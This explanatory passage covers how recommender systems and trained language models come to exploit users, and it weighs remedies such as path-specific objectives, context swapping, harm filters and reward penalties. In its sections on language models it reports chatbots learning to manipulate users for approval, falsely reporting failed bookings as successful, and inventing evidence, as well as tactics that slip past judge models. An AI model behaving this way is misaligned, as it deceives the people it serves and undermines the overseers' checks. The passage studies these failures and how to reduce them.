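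In a simulation, a recommender that planned ahead scored 7.49 on current engagement without the penalty, and slightly below zero on the other two terms. With the penalty, it scored 5.28 on engagement, and 6.21 and 4.57 on the others. Engagement fell by 30%, although an unpenalised recommender that did not plan ahead scored only 5.71. The researchers chose a setting where a recommender that planned ahead would act on its incentive to change users, so the figures do not predict how much engagement a real platform would lose.

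The method assumes that the designer knows how users choose among items, given their preferences, and can predict from past records how people would change under a recommender that nobody has yet deployed. It also penalises any harmless change that is missing from the designer's list.

Without the video feed, customers are tired in a quarter of visits, which would be the shop's safe baseline. Keeping a rested customer scrolling raises the chance that they return tired by 50 percentage points. If the next visit counts as much as the current one, keeping them scrolling also gains the shop half a percentage point of conversion over the two visits. A penalty of just over a hundredth of a sale for each extra tired visit would cancel that gain.

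In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call part of the world "delicate" if, like a person's political beliefs, it is hard to specify a goal for and easy to damage on purpose. Instead of adding a penalty, they train the learner only on the reward that its actions produce by routes that avoid the delicate part. To do this, the designer picks a default action and calculates later rewards as though the delicate part had developed under that default.

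In the shop, the delicate part is the customer's later fatigue, and the default is to let the customer go to bed. The learner now values its two choices for a rested visitor at

$$\text{let go: } 6 + 6.75\gamma \qquad \text{keep scrolling: } 5 + 6.75\gamma$$

Keeping the customer up still loses one sale tonight for every 100 visits, but the recommender no longer gets credit for the 8.25% conversion rate that would follow. Letting the customer go is therefore better at every value of $\gamma$.

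The calculation requires an estimate of how tired the customer would have been under the default. Farquhar and colleagues point out that when there is more than one step, experiments alone cannot establish the effect their method requires. The designer has to simulate the customer, apply a rule for how fatigue usually changes, or assume it stays the same.

They also identify an assumption that earlier proposals left unstated, which is that removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at changing it rarely do harm. They tested their method on the news simulation by Krueger and colleagues. Readers' interests drifted less, with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but some drift remained because the simulated readers grew fonder of whatever they saw. Even random recommendations shifted their interests somewhat. Fatigue may well be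 unstable in the same way, since an absorbing feed keeps people up whether or not the system is rewarded for it.

Krueger and colleagues call rotating competing learners among copies of the environment "context swapping". In the shop, ten versions of the bandit would serve ten groups of customers and change groups between visits. A version that kept people up late would lose sales at once, and another version would collect the extra sales later. This assumes that the groups do not influence one another and that no version returns to its old customers before the company picks a winner.

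Even in the simplest tests, the unwanted behaviour appeared up to 20% of the time with ten learners and a selection after every step. Farquhar and colleagues suggest why swapping failed in the news simulation. It slowed learning at first, which reduced the drift, but it eventually made the learners more accurate, and accurate recommendations changed readers faster.

None of this protects a customer who is already tired. In an example from the path-specific paper, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person blocks the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. The retrained agent takes the long way round, but it takes the short path if the person has fallen in by accident. A shop's recommender trained this way would not tire its customers out, but it would still show the pressure offer to anyone who arrived tired.

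### Correcting language models

Williams and colleagues tried to stop their chatbots from learning to manipulate users to get a thumbs-up. They mixed standard safety examples into each round of training, using them for up to three quarters of the data, but harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations hardly fell. Scores on tests for sycophancy and toxic language improved, so a company that relied on those tests would have thought the remedy was working.

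They also had a second model read the conversations and veto harmful ones before training. They tried several versions, including one that rated harm from one to five and one that trained the chatbot against the vetoed replies. The veto often reduced harm, but no version was clearly the best, and combining versions did not combine their benefits. In the therapy conversations, the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline cases that the second model had passed. In the booking conversations, it stopped claiming that failed bookings had gone through and learned instead to talk users out of booking. This is arguably worse for an auditor, because travellers who were talked out of booking may never suspect they were misled, while those told a false success eventually discover they have no ticket.

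The shop's message-writing model shows how a filter can produce this result. If a judge removes 60% of deadline messages from the training data, their weekly growth factor among tired visitors falls from 1.8 to $1.8 \times 0.4 = 0.72$, and those messages die out. If a gentler tactic sells to 7% of tired visitors and the judge removes only 10% of its messages, its growth factor falls from 1.4 to $1.4 \times 0.9 = 1.26$, so the filter lets the tactic that the judge detects less often keep spreading.

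Wei and colleagues had more success with the courtroom models that had learned to invent evidence. Explaining which tactics were acceptable, or first training the models on 614 honest examples of persuasion, reduced misconduct at first. But the models quickly returned to their old methods once training rewarded only changing the juror's mind. Sometimes a model wrote in its reasoning that a tactic was not allowed, then used it in its speech anyway.

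Changing the reward helped more. The researchers subtracted 0.3 for each kind of misconduct that a judge model found in a case, on a scale where moving the juror from certain of innocence to certain of guilt earned 1. Guidance and penalties together cut misconduct by more than half. Adding honest examples from a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, brought the reductions to 72.1% for the smaller model and 60.5% for the larger one, the best trade-off they found. These models became 31.0% and 48.5% more persuasive during training, respectively. Without the penalty, the smaller model's effect on the juror had grown by about three quarters, though from a different starting point.

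The same judge imposed the penalties and measured the results, so some of the improvement may come from tactics it does not detect. False and distorted claims were harder to reduce than bullying language.

After extra training in spotting fabrications, the models identified invented claims almost perfectly but used about as many improper tactics as before. The reward still favoured false claims that worked. A shop could similarly teach its sales assistant what a misleading deadline is and find that it kept writing them.

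### Using the same signal to protect people

A company that knows when people are tired can use the information to restrain its own sales system. The time of day led the shop's learner to the pressure offer when it was the learner's only clue, but the shop can also use it to limit the learner. Suppose the learner can recognise fatigue, but the shop forbids pressure offers late at night. The learner still targets tired visitors during the day, but half of tired visits now get the plain offer. Buyers' benefit rises from £270 to about £423 per 1,000 visits, which recovers half of the loss.

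Betting sites can watch for signs of gambling harm, such as repeated deposits after losses, and withhold bonuses from customers who show them. The detection need not be very accurate if the response is mild. Suppose 1% of customers are at serious risk, and a detector finds 80% of them but also flags 5% of everyone else. Only about one in seven flagged customers would be at serious risk. The other six lose little if the site stops sending them free bets for a week, but freezing their accounts would require much better evidence.

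There is little evidence that such protection works in practice, and two cases are discouraging. RTM's bookmaker had a safeguard of this kind, but it took no action, so the marketing to him continued. A video platform's bedtime videos, studied by Luo and colleagues, increased late-night use because they gave users something else to watch. Neither case shows what happens when a company detects the risk and takes an offer away.

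To test how withholding bonuses affects customers' losses and later regret, a site could randomly vary the threshold for withholding bonuses among borderline customers. People at obvious risk would still be protected.

The bookmaker's case also suggests that the protective model should be able to overrule the marketing model, and that someone whose pay does not depend on revenue should set the protective model's threshold. The protective model's score must also stay out of the marketing data, or the marketing model will learn to use it to sell.

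### The cost in lost sales

The table gives the shop's results per 1,000 visits, assuming a £20 margin on each purchase that customers keep and refunds on a quarter of regretted purchases.

| Arrangement | Purchases | Shop's margin | Buyers' benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner recognises fatigue, no limits | 67.5 | £1,294 | £270 |
| Learner sees only the clock | 61.0 | £1,180 | £354 |
| Learner recognises fatigue, no pressure offers at night | 62.5 | £1,215 | £423 |
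| Plain offer for everyone | 57.5 | £1,136 | £575 |

Limiting the offers shown at night is better for both the business and its users than hiding the fatigue data from the recommender. A recommender that can still use the time of day, but not fatigue, also shows the pressure offer to rested people who would rather have the plain one.

Ending the exploitation altogether costs the shop £158 per 1,000 visits, about 12% of its margin, and leaves buyers £305 better off. At 2,000 visits a day, the shop loses roughly £115,000 a year. If every regretted purchase led to a refund, the cost would be only £32.50 per 1,000 visits, so shops whose customers rarely get refunds have the most to lose.

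The owners bear this cost first. The manager who makes the change sees daily orders fall from 135 to 115, and the sales dashboard shows no benefit in return. A rival that keeps the pressure offer earns more from each visitor and can outbid the shop for advertising. A company may therefore be unwilling to act alone, even if it would accept a rule that binds all its competitors.

The shop may also try to pass the £158 cost on to customers. Spread over 57.5 purchases, it would add about £2.75 to each, if the higher price drove nobody away. Rested customers make nearly four fifths of those purchases, and they might reasonably resent paying more to end a practice that never harmed them. But if competition had already led the shop to lower its prices using the profit from tired customers, rested customers had been getting a discount that tired ones paid for.
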